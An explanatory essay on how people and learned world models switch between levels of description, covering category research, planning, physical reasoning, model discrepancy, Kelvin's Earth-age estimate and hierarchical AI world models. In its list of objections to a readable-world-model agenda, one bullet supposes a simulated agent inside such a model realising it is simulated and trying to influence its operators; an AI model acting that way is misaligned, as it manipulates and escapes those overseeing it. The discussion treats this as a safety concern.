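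### Why people say "chair"

People also start from a habitual level when they recognise things. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) compared names at three levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". Using one name for many different objects is also coarse-graining, although it groups separate objects, whereas the earlier examples grouped the possible states of a single object.

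Their explanation uses cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. A category's score is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members share. In a shop with 10 kitchen chairs, 10 living-room chairs and 20 tables, everything has legs, only the chairs have seats and backs, and only the kitchen chairs have hard wooden seats.

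| Category | Legs | Seat | Back | Hard wooden seat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1 | not shared | not shared | not shared | 1 |
| Chair | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | not shared | 2.5 |
| Kitchen chair | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |

"Chair" scores highest, and Rosch and colleagues call its level the basic level. "Furniture" scores low because its members have little in common. "Kitchen chair" scores lower than "chair" because kitchen chairs share most of their common features with other chairs.

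They tested the idea by asking 200 students to list the attributes of objects, with 20 students for each name, and counted an attribute if at least six of the 20 listed it. After judges had corrected the lists, "furniture" had no common attributes. Chairs, tables and lamps averaged 7.0, and more specific kinds, such as kitchen chairs, averaged 7.8. Nearly all the shared attributes are therefore gained in moving from furniture to chair. When other students described the movements they would make in using each object, the counts for the same three levels were 1, 11.7 and 12.3. People sit down on a kitchen chair much as they sit down on any other, but there is no standard way to use furniture. Tversky and Hemenway (1984) later argued in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* that the basic level stands out because its members share parts, such as a seat and a back.

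The basic level is also the quickest to use. Students heard a name, saw a photograph and pressed a key to confirm that the two matched. They took 535 milliseconds on average for names like "chair", 591 for names like "furniture" and 659 for names like "kitchen chair".

In another experiment, students wrote down what each picture showed. One group had a packet with two kinds of chair, two kinds of table and so on, so only the specific names would have told the pictures apart. They still gave the basic name 530 times out of 540, although a separate test showed that students like them knew most of the other names. Nobody had asked them to tell the pictures apart, so a vague answer had no drawback. The result shows that people have a strong default level, but not that they weigh advantages and disadvantages each time they speak.

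The default level depends on what a person knows. Rosch and colleagues had expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic, but their students treated "tree" and "fish" that way. They wondered whether a fish expert would have done the same. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested bird and dog experts, who used specific names as often as basic ones in their own field and recognised specific kinds just as fast. This may be because experts know more attributes that distinguish specific kinds. In the shop, a dealer who knows one more attribute that only kitchen chairs have would raise the total for kitchen chairs from 2.25 to 3.25, above the total for chairs.

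### What people leave out of a plan

Planning calls for a choice that fits the task at hand. A person crossing a cluttered room may need to think about the sofa today and the lamp tomorrow. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose a simplified picture of the task, c, to maximise

value(c) = U(plan made with c) − number of things in c.

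U measures how well the plan works in the real room, not the simplified one. Someone who drags a coffee table backwards without thinking about the couch falls over it, even though her plan works in the simplified room.

Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes on a screen. The scoring deducted one point for each step and one for each obstacle kept in mind, so an obstacle was worth thinking about if ignoring it would lengthen the route by more than one step. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers' program tried all 128 combinations of obstacles to work out which ones an ideal planner would think about. The researchers then classified each of the 84 obstacles by whether the program selected it and by whether people noticed it, and the two classifications had a correlation of about 0.52.

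To test whether people simply remember whatever they looked at or passed close to, the team built mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best route. They asked 78 people afterwards which of two positions had held an obstacle. Two control groups took the same memory test. One had looked at the mazes without planning, and the other had followed a trail of crumbs along a route somebody else had planned. The theory still helped to predict what the planners remembered after the team allowed for what the controls remembered.

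This is good evidence that people keep the useful obstacles in mind, but the theory does not explain how they find them. The program tested every simplification in the full maze, which is the work that simplifying is supposed to avoid. Ho and colleagues say they are not describing the steps people go through.

Chen and colleagues offer such steps. Their model begins with little more than the start, the goal and the walls that every maze has. It simulates moving a little way along a path, checks what lies just ahead in the real scene, and adds any obstacle in the way. It gradually drops obstacles that have not mattered for a while. The model avoids the regress because it never evaluates a simplification as a whole.

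They compared the two models on data from Ho's experiments. For people's memory of obstacles, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.95 for their model and 0.93 for Ho's. In two experiments where people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, the new model did much better, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 against 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho's. Those experiments suit the new model, though, because someone who can't see the whole maze has to explore it piece by piece. The new model also uses fewer objects on average, since it leaves out obstacles on routes it never evaluates.

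In these tasks, objects affect each other only when they are close, and everything stays in view. The model relies on both conditions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies Ho's theory to a driver changing lanes, where both may be roughly true. They aren't both true of a cracked weld hidden under a seat, so the host could look ahead at every step on her way to the chair and never see a reason to think about welds.

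### Simulation and short cuts

Leaving out the lamp makes a plan simpler, but it does not change how the planner thinks about the sofa. Experiments on falling and bouncing objects come closer to a change of level, because people can predict the same event either by imagining the motion step by step or by applying a rule, such as that a ball can't pass through a table.

In *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people's reaction time*, Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022) timed people as they reasoned about a ball's path and found signs of both simulation and abstract reasoning. In a fuller 2025 paper, *Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning*, they asked people whether a falling ball would touch a target. They proposed that people simulate the ball's motion but replace part of the simulation with a straight line when they can. In support of this, they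 found that people took longer when no straight line was available, even when the motion to be simulated lasted just as long in both cases. People also made the mistakes expected from drawing a straight line where the ball would have curved or bounced.

Other studies find that people switch methods when simulation becomes laborious. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation-Heuristics Dual-Process Model for Intuitive Physics*, asked people to predict how far they would have to tip a container before marbles poured out. A simulation matched people's answers well in the simpler cases, but a straight-line rule matched them better once the simulation would have taken longer than a certain limit. Zhu, Hamrick and colleagues, in *A resource-rational model of physical abstraction for efficient mental simulation*, suggest that a reasoner can also save effort by treating several objects as one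 when there are too many to simulate separately, as when someone moving ten stacked chairs thinks about one stack.

Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) describe the choice between simulating and applying rules as a search for a good enough answer with the least effort. The findings fit that description, but they would also fit a much cruder strategy. A person who gives up simulating after a few seconds would show the same switch without ever estimating the benefit of simulating longer, because elapsed time could be her cue to switch, as the creak is for the host.

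A reasoner may also use a fine and a coarse description of the same object at once. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) compares people's minds to video games, which often draw an object in detail but use a much rougher shape to detect collisions. A game might draw every bar in a chair's back but treat the chair as two boxes when a character walks into it. A player will notice the difference only if she tries to reach between the bars.

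### When both models are wrong

The two boxes and the drawing disagree about whether an arm can pass through the back of the chair, and the game's designer knows which is right. But the host often doesn't know whether to trust her furniture model or the engineer's figures. The obvious remedy is to give each model some initial trust and update it with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

This remedy comes with a guarantee, which Demski and Garrabrant explain by treating the models as experts. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a Bayesian reasoner's total score never falls behind the best expert's by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on how much she trusted that expert at the start. If the host begins with equal trust in two models, she never falls more than one bit behind the better one, however long she goes on predicting. But the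 guarantee compares her only with the single model that does better overall, and she may need one model in some situations and the other in the rest.

Suppose the furniture model gives a chair a 99.9% chance of holding, whatever the guest does. The engineer's model gives 99% for ordinary sitting and 50% for a guest who rocks hard on the back legs. The true chances are 99.9% and 50%, so each model is wrong about one situation. If the host starts out trusting the two models equally, the odds between them might move like this.

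| What happens next | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary sittings, with one collapse | 840 to 1 for the furniture model |
| A rocking guest's chair collapses | 1.7 to 1 for the furniture model |
| Another rocking guest's chair collapses | 300 to 1 for the engineer's model |
| 1,000 more ordinary sittings, with one collapse | 3 to 1 for the furniture model |

In the long run, the host will come to believe the engineer's model if more than about one guest rocks for every 410 ordinary sittings, and the furniture model if fewer do. Either way, she ends up trusting one model completely, even in a situation where the other is right. She could add a third hypothesis that uses the furniture model for ordinary sitting and the engineer's for rocking, and updating by Bayes' rule would soon make it the most probable. But to think of that hypothesis, she must already suspect where each model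 fails.

Logical uncertainty adds a second difficulty, because Bayes' rule needs each hypothesis to give a probability for each observation. A theory of the chair's atoms implies some probability that the chair will creak at dinner, but no one has calculated it, so the host can't tell whether a creak counts for or against the theory. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to weighing things without knowing which pan of the scales to put the weights in. Even a clear failure is ambiguous, because if the engineer says that a chair will hold and it breaks, the fault may be in her theory of steel or in her arithmetic.

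One partial answer is a 2016 theory called logical induction. The usual defence of Bayesian reasoning is that no series of bets is certain to take money from a perfectly consistent reasoner. Logical induction sets a weaker standard because it considers only bets that someone could work out quickly. A bounded reasoner might meet that standard, but the theory gives her no method for translating between descriptions of furniture and descriptions of atoms.

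### Correcting a cheap model with an expensive one

Statisticians have a more practical way to use two models that disagree, which is to learn how they differ. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set it out in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code When Fast Approximations Are Available* (2000). They assume that

accurate(x) = ρ × cheap(x) + δ(x).

Here x is the situation, such as the load on a seat. The number ρ rescales the fast model's answer, and δ(x) is the discrepancy that remains, which may vary with x. The method models δ as a smooth but unknown curve and estimates it from a few runs of the accurate model. It also gives error bars, which widen as x moves away from the situations in those runs.

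Suppose a manufacturer wants to know how far a thin steel seat will sag. A formula takes no time to use, while a detailed simulation runs all night. She uses the formula for every load and runs the simulation for three of them. (The figures are invented.)

| Load | Formula | Formula × 1.25 | Simulation | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 2.0 mm | 2.5 mm | 2.6 mm | +0.1 mm |
| 60 kg | 3.0 mm | 3.75 mm | not run | ? |
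| 80 kg | 4.0 mm | 5.0 mm | 5.1 mm | +0.1 mm |
| 120 kg | 6.0 mm | 7.5 mm | 7.4 mm | −0.1 mm |

Multiplying by 1.25 fits the three simulations best. The discrepancy is +0.1 mm on both sides of 60 kg, so she estimates it at +0.1 mm there too and predicts a sag of 3.85 mm. The formula alone would have given 3 mm. (Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate ρ and δ together, by a more careful method than reading between neighbours.)

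The host with the rocking guests lacked a correction that depends on the situation. With one, she could keep the furniture model for everyday use and learn that it needs a large correction when somebody rocks and hardly any otherwise. She would no longer have to choose one model to believe everywhere.

The method can't be trusted far from the cases it has learned from. At 300 kg the seat may bend permanently, and three runs at loads where the steel springs back provide no evidence of that. The error bars would be wide at 300 kg, but they depend on the discrepancy behaving as it did in those runs. Both models must also predict the same quantity, so somebody first has to decide what in the simulation counts as "the sag of the seat".

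The 2000 method takes the slower model as the standard and corrects the faster one to match it. If the simulation is wrong about steel, the corrected formula will be wrong in the same way. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan added a second discrepancy, between a model and measurements of the real world. This makes a model's adjustable constants harder to determine, because the same measurements may fit either a stiff seat with one discrepancy or a soft seat with another. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that ignoring the discrepancy can produce constants that are precise but wrong, and that including it fixes this only if one already knows something about its shape.

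### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Reasoners sometimes treat the more fundamental model as the standard, just as the 2000 method treats the one that needs more computation. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did this in the 1860s when he calculated the Earth's age from its heat loss.

Kelvin assumed that the Earth began at about 3,900°C throughout and had been cooling ever since, with heat moving outwards only by conduction, as it does along a poker. The rock near the surface cools first, so the temperature there at first rises steeply with depth, and the rise becomes gentler as the cooling spreads inwards. Miners had found that it gets hotter by about 36.5°C per kilometre. The time needed to reach that figure is

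t = T² / (π × κ × G²),

where T is the starting temperature above that of the surface, G is the increase in temperature per metre of depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. With κ = 1.18 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, this gives about 98 million years. Kelvin allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million, and by 1897 he had settled on 20 to 40 million.

Many geologists thought Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low. They had no theory of the Earth's heat, but they could see thick beds of rock that rivers and seas had laid down slowly, and great valleys that water had cut. Charles Darwin had guessed that one valley in southern England took 300 million years to wear away, a figure he later withdrew. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the geologists were right that Kelvin's figure was too low. But many of them argued for only about 100 million years,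 which is too low by a factor of about 45.

The law of heat conduction was correct, and engineers still use it. Kelvin's mistake was to apply it to a rigid Earth. In his calculation, only the outermost hundred kilometres or so cool in 98 million years. In the real Earth, hot rock deep inside creeps upwards and carries heat with it, so the temperature near the surface keeps rising steeply with depth for much longer. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, saw this possibility in 1895. He kept the miners' measurements, supposed that heat moves more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface, and found that the Earth could be two or three billion years old.

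Kelvin did his calculation before anyone had discovered radioactivity, which heats the Earth and is often blamed for his error. But Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter argued in 2007 that adding this heat to his rigid Earth would hardly have changed his answer, because the extra heat from deep down would not have had time to get out.

Kelvin was more confident because he had also calculated a short age for the sun, but he had assumed that its only source of energy was its own contraction, which left out nuclear fusion. His two results agreed, but each depended on an assumption he could not check. One reader of MIRI's text quotes a similar warning from Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, who wrote in a study of military simulations that detailed models rest on "context-sensitive assumptions, some of which are tacit".

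Perry's approach also suits an engineer who predicts the collapse of a chair that people have used for twenty years. If somebody sat on it once a day, it has held about 7,300 times. By Laplace's rule of thumb, the chance that it fails next time is 1 in 7,302, or about 0.00014. That is well below the 0.001 at which inspection becomes worthwhile, so the host can sit down while the engineer looks for her mistake. She should treat the twenty-year record as a fact and ask which of her assumptions would have to change to fit it. She might start with the thickness of the tube wall, which she can measure in a minute at an open end.

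Laplace's rule assumes that the next sitting will be like the earlier ones. If somebody dropped the chair down the stairs this morning, the record dates from when the chair was in better condition, so the host should listen to the engineer.

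## Can a learned world model change levels as people do?

The host thinks of her chair as furniture until it creaks. Then she thinks about its welds, and once she has checked them she goes back to counting places at the table. A learned world model would need five things to do the same:

- representations at several levels, such as one for where the chair stands and another for the forces in its frame;
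- learned maps between them, up from those forces to "it will hold" and down from "a guest is sitting on it" to a load on each leg;
- an estimate of how wrong each level is likely to be in the present situation, since the furniture model is reliable for sitting and poor for rocking;
- a rule for switching, like the host's habit of inspecting a chair that creaks;
- a way to repair contradictions, so that when two levels disagree the model can find the faulty assumption and correct it.

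Mapping down is harder than mapping up, because the model has to pick one of the many low-level states that fit the high-level description. People can do all five, though often badly. None of the systems below combines them in one learned model, and most have only the representations and part of the maps.

### What a learner can safely merge

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers in this field call a coarse-graining map a state abstraction and judge it by the decisions it leads to.

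In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared the main conditions for merging states. The strictest condition allows a learner to merge two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of merged states. This is lumpability with actions and rewards added, and it lets the host merge red chairs with blue ones. A looser condition requires only that each action have the same long-run value in both states if the learner chooses optimally afterwards. A learner that merges such states can still find the best course of action.

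Merging states just because they have the same best action is riskier. Suppose the left-hand room has a sound chair, the right-hand room has a wobbly stool, and sitting down is the best action in either room. If the host merges the two states, she will still do the right thing once she is inside, but at the door she can no longer tell that the left-hand room is better.

States rarely match exactly, so a learner needs to know what a near match costs. Suppose the long-run value of any action differs by at most ε between merged states, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is less than 1. David Abel, Ellis Hershkowitz and Littman proved in 2016 that a learner who plans with the merged states loses at most

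2ε / (1 − γ)²

in long-run value. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because errors in the merged values feed into one another from step to step. The other is there because the learner may act on a wrong value at every step.

If each dinner is worth between 0 and 1 to the host and γ is 0.9, her long-run value is at most 10, and an ε of 0.01 reduces that value by at most 2. If γ is 0.99, with the same ε, her long-run value is at most 100 and the bound on the loss is 200, which is more than she could lose. The real loss may be far smaller than the bound, since the bound allows for the worst case throughout.

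These conditions are hard to use because finding the long-run values means solving the detailed problem first. They also depend on the reward. MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2020, learns a model that only has to predict rewards, long-run values and good moves, so it can drop everything that doesn't affect the score. If the host began to care about colour, a model like this might contain no information about it.

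### Slow models above fast ones

Most attempts to give a learned model several levels separate the levels by timescale. An upper model predicts over long spans and supplies targets, and a lower model fills in the steps.

This makes planning much easier. Suppose a robot must make 12 moves in a row and has four options for each. There are 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences. If an upper model splits the journey into three stretches of four moves and considers four endpoints for each stretch, there are 4³ = 64 plans to compare at the upper level and 3 × 4⁴ = 768 move sequences to compare at the lower level. This reduction helps only if the robot can reach the endpoints.

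*Orbis 2* (2026), which presents a hierarchical model for driving, discusses two earlier hierarchical systems. One is Director, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2022), which learns from camera images. Its upper part chooses a target every eight steps, and its lower part earns a reward for reaching it. Each target is a point in a latent space, where a network represents images as lists of numbers. Director learned which targets to choose, but its designers set the eight-step interval, and both parts use the same single-level world model.

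Christian Gumbsch and colleagues made the time span adjustable in THICK (2024). Part of the lower model's state may change only occasionally, for example when a character in a game picks up a key. The upper model learns to predict the next such change, however far off it is. THICK therefore learns how long a high-level step lasts, although its designers fixed the number of levels at two.

Some of the strongest world models have no such hierarchy. DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4, from later that year, learned only from recordings of play and found diamonds in a small share of its attempts, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Both models predict one short step at a time. These results suggest that a reasoner can complete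 long tasks without explicit levels if it has enough practice or enough recordings.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, may rely on people to supply the level of description it lacks. Like other joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), it predicts a latent representation of what comes next without generating the image. After training on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. But for picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, the researchers gave it pictures of the intermediate stages and set in advance when it would move from one to the next.

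### Levels that learn what to leave out

In 2026 several teams added an upper level to JEPAs. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced HWM, in which models with different time steps share one latent space. The slow model's predictions can therefore serve directly as the fast model's targets, without a map between levels. However, the slow model has to represent all the detail that the fast one uses.

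Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, gave each level a latent space of its own. One step at each level spans two steps of the level below. An encoder E turns a lower-level state into an upper-level one, and a predictor F forecasts the next upper-level state. Training adjusts both to reduce

‖F(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖².

Here x is the lower-level state now, x′ is the lower-level state one upper step later, and a summarises the actions in between. This is the commuting condition again, but with both the summary and the high-level rule learned. A summary that never changes would satisfy the condition perfectly but be useless, so the team added a term that forces the summaries to spread out.

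The planner starts at the top level, where it searches for coarse actions that should end close to the goal. The first state it predicts there becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to motor commands. To compare a fine plan with its target, the planner passes the plan's predicted result through E. H-JEPA therefore learns to map fine states to coarse ones, but not the reverse. To get from a coarse target to a fine plan, it adjusts the plan until E's output matches the target.

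Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze using camera images. A model with one level succeeded in 18% of tasks. The middle column below shows the results when the planner searched only at the bottom level but measured its distance from the goal in the best of the upper levels.

| Levels in the model | Upper level used only to measure distance | Full hierarchical planning |
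|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 63% |

Measuring distance at an upper level helps because the bottom level represents the pose of every leg, and the distance to the goal measured there barely changes until the robot is nearly at the goal. In the upper levels, the distance rises smoothly along the corridors. But with three levels, measuring distance this way accounts for little of the gain, so breaking up the journey must matter more. Separate latent spaces matter too, since a three-level version of HWM did only a little over half as well as H-JEPA.

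The improvement need not mean that the upper levels predict better. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that long plans can also fail because the search is too hard, and cites work in which a planner with a limited budget struggled even with a strong world model. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses a design close to H-JEPA's, with a learned map from the predicted results of low-level plans to a separate high-level space for comparison.

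H-JEPA learned what to leave out without being given rules for it. Its upper levels dropped information about the robot's legs but kept the robot's position, because the legs swing back and forth too fast to predict far ahead. This happened only in tasks where some things changed much faster than others. In tasks with a block or a cube to move, the fastest changes were less than twice as fast as the slowest, and the upper levels dropped little.

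Speed is also an unreliable guide to what matters. An upper level trained this way would probably keep the chair's position and drop its creak, which is brief and hard to predict, but the host uses the creak to decide when to think about the welds.

Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with videos of real robots, in which the room, the lighting and the objects changed from one recording to the next. The model learned to represent the room, which is easy to predict because it stays the same throughout a recording, but it ignored the robot arm, so its plans were worthless. The team fixed this by also training the model to infer the action taken between two successive states, which forced it to represent whatever the actions changed. Adding a second level improved the plans further, but the team only compared them with recorded human control and never ran them on a robot.

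### A design with a switch

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) object to training a model only to predict its own latent states, because it can get a perfect score by representing everything identically. They would also train it to predict the next observation, such as an image or a sound. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in latent states is never much larger than the error in observations, so a model can have a small latent error and still predict observations badly.

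The problem with the robot videos supports their concern, although Zhang and colleagues solved it without predicting images. The proof is weaker as an objection to higher levels, because a high-level description is supposed to miss some errors. For example, a planner choosing a route through a maze doesn't need to be penalized for predicting the wrong knee angle.

Their alternative is called PAN, and its example task is a mountaineering expedition. It has three levels:

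- a diffusion model, which generates predictions by gradually removing noise, for fine sensory detail such as whether a foothold is secure;
- a model that predicts sequences of learned symbols standing for pieces of images, sounds and so on;
- a large language model for long-range plans, such as which route to take.

Xing and colleagues defend the use of symbols by proving that strings of symbols can express arbitrarily small differences, and that lengthening the strings is a more efficient way to do so than enlarging the vocabulary. For example, suppose we want to give a chair's position to the nearest millimetre in a hall ten metres long, wide and high. We would need 10¹² words to give every position its own word, but with a vocabulary of just ten digits we can specify any position in a string of 12.

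PAN has a "Learned Switch" meant to combine the levels as a task demands, whereas the other designs have no rule for switching. But the essay does not explain how the switch would choose, does not mention it when describing training, and leaves results to a separate paper. The table compares the designs on all five requirements.

| System | Levels | Maps between levels | Estimate of error | Switching | Repair |
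|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | One world model with two controllers | Learned code for targets | None | New target every eight steps | None |
| THICK | Two, learned | Learned | None | Learned timing of high-level steps | None |
| HWM | Several time steps in one space | Not needed | None | Fixed time steps | Replans after acting |
| H-JEPA | Two to four, learned | Up learned, down by search | None | Fixed time steps | Replans after acting |
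| PAN (proposed) | Three, chosen by designers | Learned encoder and decoder | Not specified | Learned, but not specified how | Not specified |

Replanning corrects the plan but doesn't change the model. H-JEPA already computes the distance between an upper-level target and the summary of the best fine-level plan. If that distance stays large, either the upper level has predicted something impossible or the search has failed. The planner uses the distance only to choose actions, whereas a person like the host would also take a large distance as a reason to doubt one of her models.

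### Predicting orbits without the force law

A network might learn a second level without anyone building one in. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that acts on the planet at every moment:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r².

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. An ellipse describes a whole orbit in a few numbers, while the force law describes the motion at a finer level, one short step at a time. The law also covers cases that the ellipse does not, such as a spacecraft that fires its engine and leaves its old ellipse.

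The team simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and learned from 20 billion tokens, the separate symbols that such a network reads. On new solar systems its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.)

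To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five different samples produced five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

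This comparison was not quite fair. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, but the force on it does, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. The team allowed for this by supplying two labelled forces from every test system, though the rival method received the masses themselves. The formula was still wrong when they tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their positions reveal the masses.

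They found similar behaviour in the board game Othello. Networks that almost always chose legal moves were poor at telling apart boards that allowed the same next moves. The networks had coarse-grained the board by what mattered for predicting the next move, which is too coarse for other questions about the game.

The experiment shows that a network can predict almost perfectly and still fail to use the underlying law when it has to learn something new. It leaves open whether transformers can learn the law and whether this one contained any trace of it.

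Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

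Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, with noise added so the networks learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network received as input, and checked which quantities they could compute from its internal values with a linear formula.

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
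| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

We can see why two positions lead to the force if we write out the next one. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + (force / mass) × Δt².

A network given only two positions has to compute the last term from the planet's position, whereas one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and extrapolate along it. Fitting an ellipse also gave better long-range forecasts, because averaging over many points reduces the effect of noise.

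The result from Liu and colleagues is good evidence that transformers can represent forces. It does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a network uses the law in a new task, because Liu and colleagues tested only whether the force is represented inside the network. Liu and colleagues also already knew the form of Newton's law, so they knew what to look for and chose two positions accordingly. They used one time interval, whereas Vafa and colleagues used two.

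Judged by the five requirements, each network used only one level, which the researchers determined by choosing how much of the past to include in its input. An astronomer uses the ellipse to predict where Mars will be next year and the force law to plan a spacecraft's course, and she knows how to derive one from the other. Neither study tested whether a network could do the same.

### Dropping a level by writing a program

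A language model can move to a more detailed level of description by using a program. Suppose someone asks it whether a 5 kg chair will fall over if a guest leans back by 20 degrees. It can answer from what people usually write about chairs, or it can write and run a short program that calculates the answer from the chair's dimensions and weight, then report the result.

Language models don't always do this when they should. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the rest as text, and most of their answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data. In the printed example, force times squared distance is about 0.0212 at both of the labelled points shown, so a program could have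 filled in the other 440 forces by dividing that constant by the squared distance.

In 2022 a team at Google tested a system called Mind's Eye, which turned physics questions into code for a simulator and gave the results to a language model. The models' accuracy rose by an average of 28 percentage points when they had seen no worked examples, and by 46 points when they had seen a few. The designers had set the system to send every question to the simulator.

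Other systems write the simulator themselves. In WorldCoder (2024), by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, a language model writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do in a simple game. When the program wrongly predicts the result of an observed move, the language model rewrites the program. In 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn the rules of a game and some sample play into a program, then used ordinary search to choose moves. They tested this method on ten games, four of them newly invented. In nine of the ten, it did at least as well as the same kind of language model playing directly.

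These systems come closer to meeting the five requirements than the hierarchical networks do. They have two levels, words and code, and the language model translates between them in both directions. Comparing the program's predictions with what happened gives a rough estimate of its error, and rewriting the program is a form of repair. The switching rule is the weakest part, because the designers either set it in advance or leave the language model to determine when a program is worth writing.

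Games are also an easy case, because they have exact rules that fit in a short program. For a chair, somebody has to decide what the program should include. A standard rigid-body simulator doesn't model cracks, so it would predict that the half-welded chair holds, and the error would show only when somebody sat on it.

### Learning a model that people can read

Thane Ruthenis wants to go further and produce a whole world model as readable code. In *Research Agenda*, he proposes an automatic process that would turn a large body of data into such a model, organised from the most general concepts down to the details. The model would have no goals of its own. People would use it to look for, for example, new medical treatments or ways to make more powerful AI safe.

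He argues that such a model must be possible because people have one, built by chunking, as when we understand a body through its organs. We can also consider just one part of a system in more detail. To predict how a recession will affect one company, we don't work out its effects on every other company. He reasons that if the world allows this, the shortest complete description of the data would have the same structure, since it would store each shared regularity only once.

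To keep the result readable, he would measure length in a language people know, such as Python. Any description that used a neural network would then be long, because every parameter would count. If the process needed unfamiliar concepts, the shortest way to introduce them would be through a chain of brief definitions that a person could follow.

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first and best developed is how to learn an abstraction from many examples of the details beneath it, for which he relies on work on natural latents. The second is harder because the details keep changing. When somebody carries a chair across a room, it appears in different parts of the camera's image, so no fixed map from pixels to "chair" works, and the model has to find the right map each time. The third is how to sort raw data into sets of examples of the same thing. A learner needs these sets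 to learn concepts, but it can't form them without already having the concepts. He says he has only preliminary ideas about this problem.

A short description may not be readable. As Demski showed in contrasting compression with condensation, the shortest way to store information can make it hard to look up, so a readable model may have to be somewhat longer than the shortest one. There is also no general method for finding the shortest description. Human brains learn with reasonable resources, but that doesn't tell us how to build a process that does the same.

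Readers of the proposal raised other objections:

- A model can't learn everything, so something has to decide what is worth learning, and one reader argued that only an agent with wants can do that. He could learn endless facts about wrinkled shirts if he cared about them. Ruthenis replied that people can choose the data, and that a good model builds specific concepts, such as a triangular light bulb, only when someone needs them.
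- A researcher in program induction, the field that studies how to learn programs from examples, said that the plan would require something close to a complete solution of that field's problem. The field already uses neural networks and layered concepts, and he could not see what Ruthenis would add. Ruthenis said that he was using different tools and offered to give his reasons in private.
- Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn very complex sequences must itself be complex. Ruthenis answered that complex things can still be readable. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but anyone can find an article in it.
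- An accurate model of the world would include models of people and other agents, and one of them might work out that it was in a simulation and try to influence whoever was running it. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, for instance by modelling only biology or physics. The reader doubted that this would work, because agents have shaped nearly everything we observe.
- Anyone who had such a powerful learning method could use it to build a dangerous agent. Ruthenis agreed and said he would share the details only with people he trusted.

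The objection from program induction is the most serious, because the proposal has not yet produced a working method. Its goal is a model with readable levels and maps between them, but it includes little about how the model would estimate its own errors or decide when to go into more detail. A person reading the model could do some of that herself.

Another reader asked what happens to a concept when the model improves. We want to say that "water" meant the same thing before and after chemists learned that it is H₂O. But the earlier and later models make different predictions, and the theorems about natural latents apply only to reasoners who agree on their predictions.

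## What happens to a goal when the model it was stated in is replaced?

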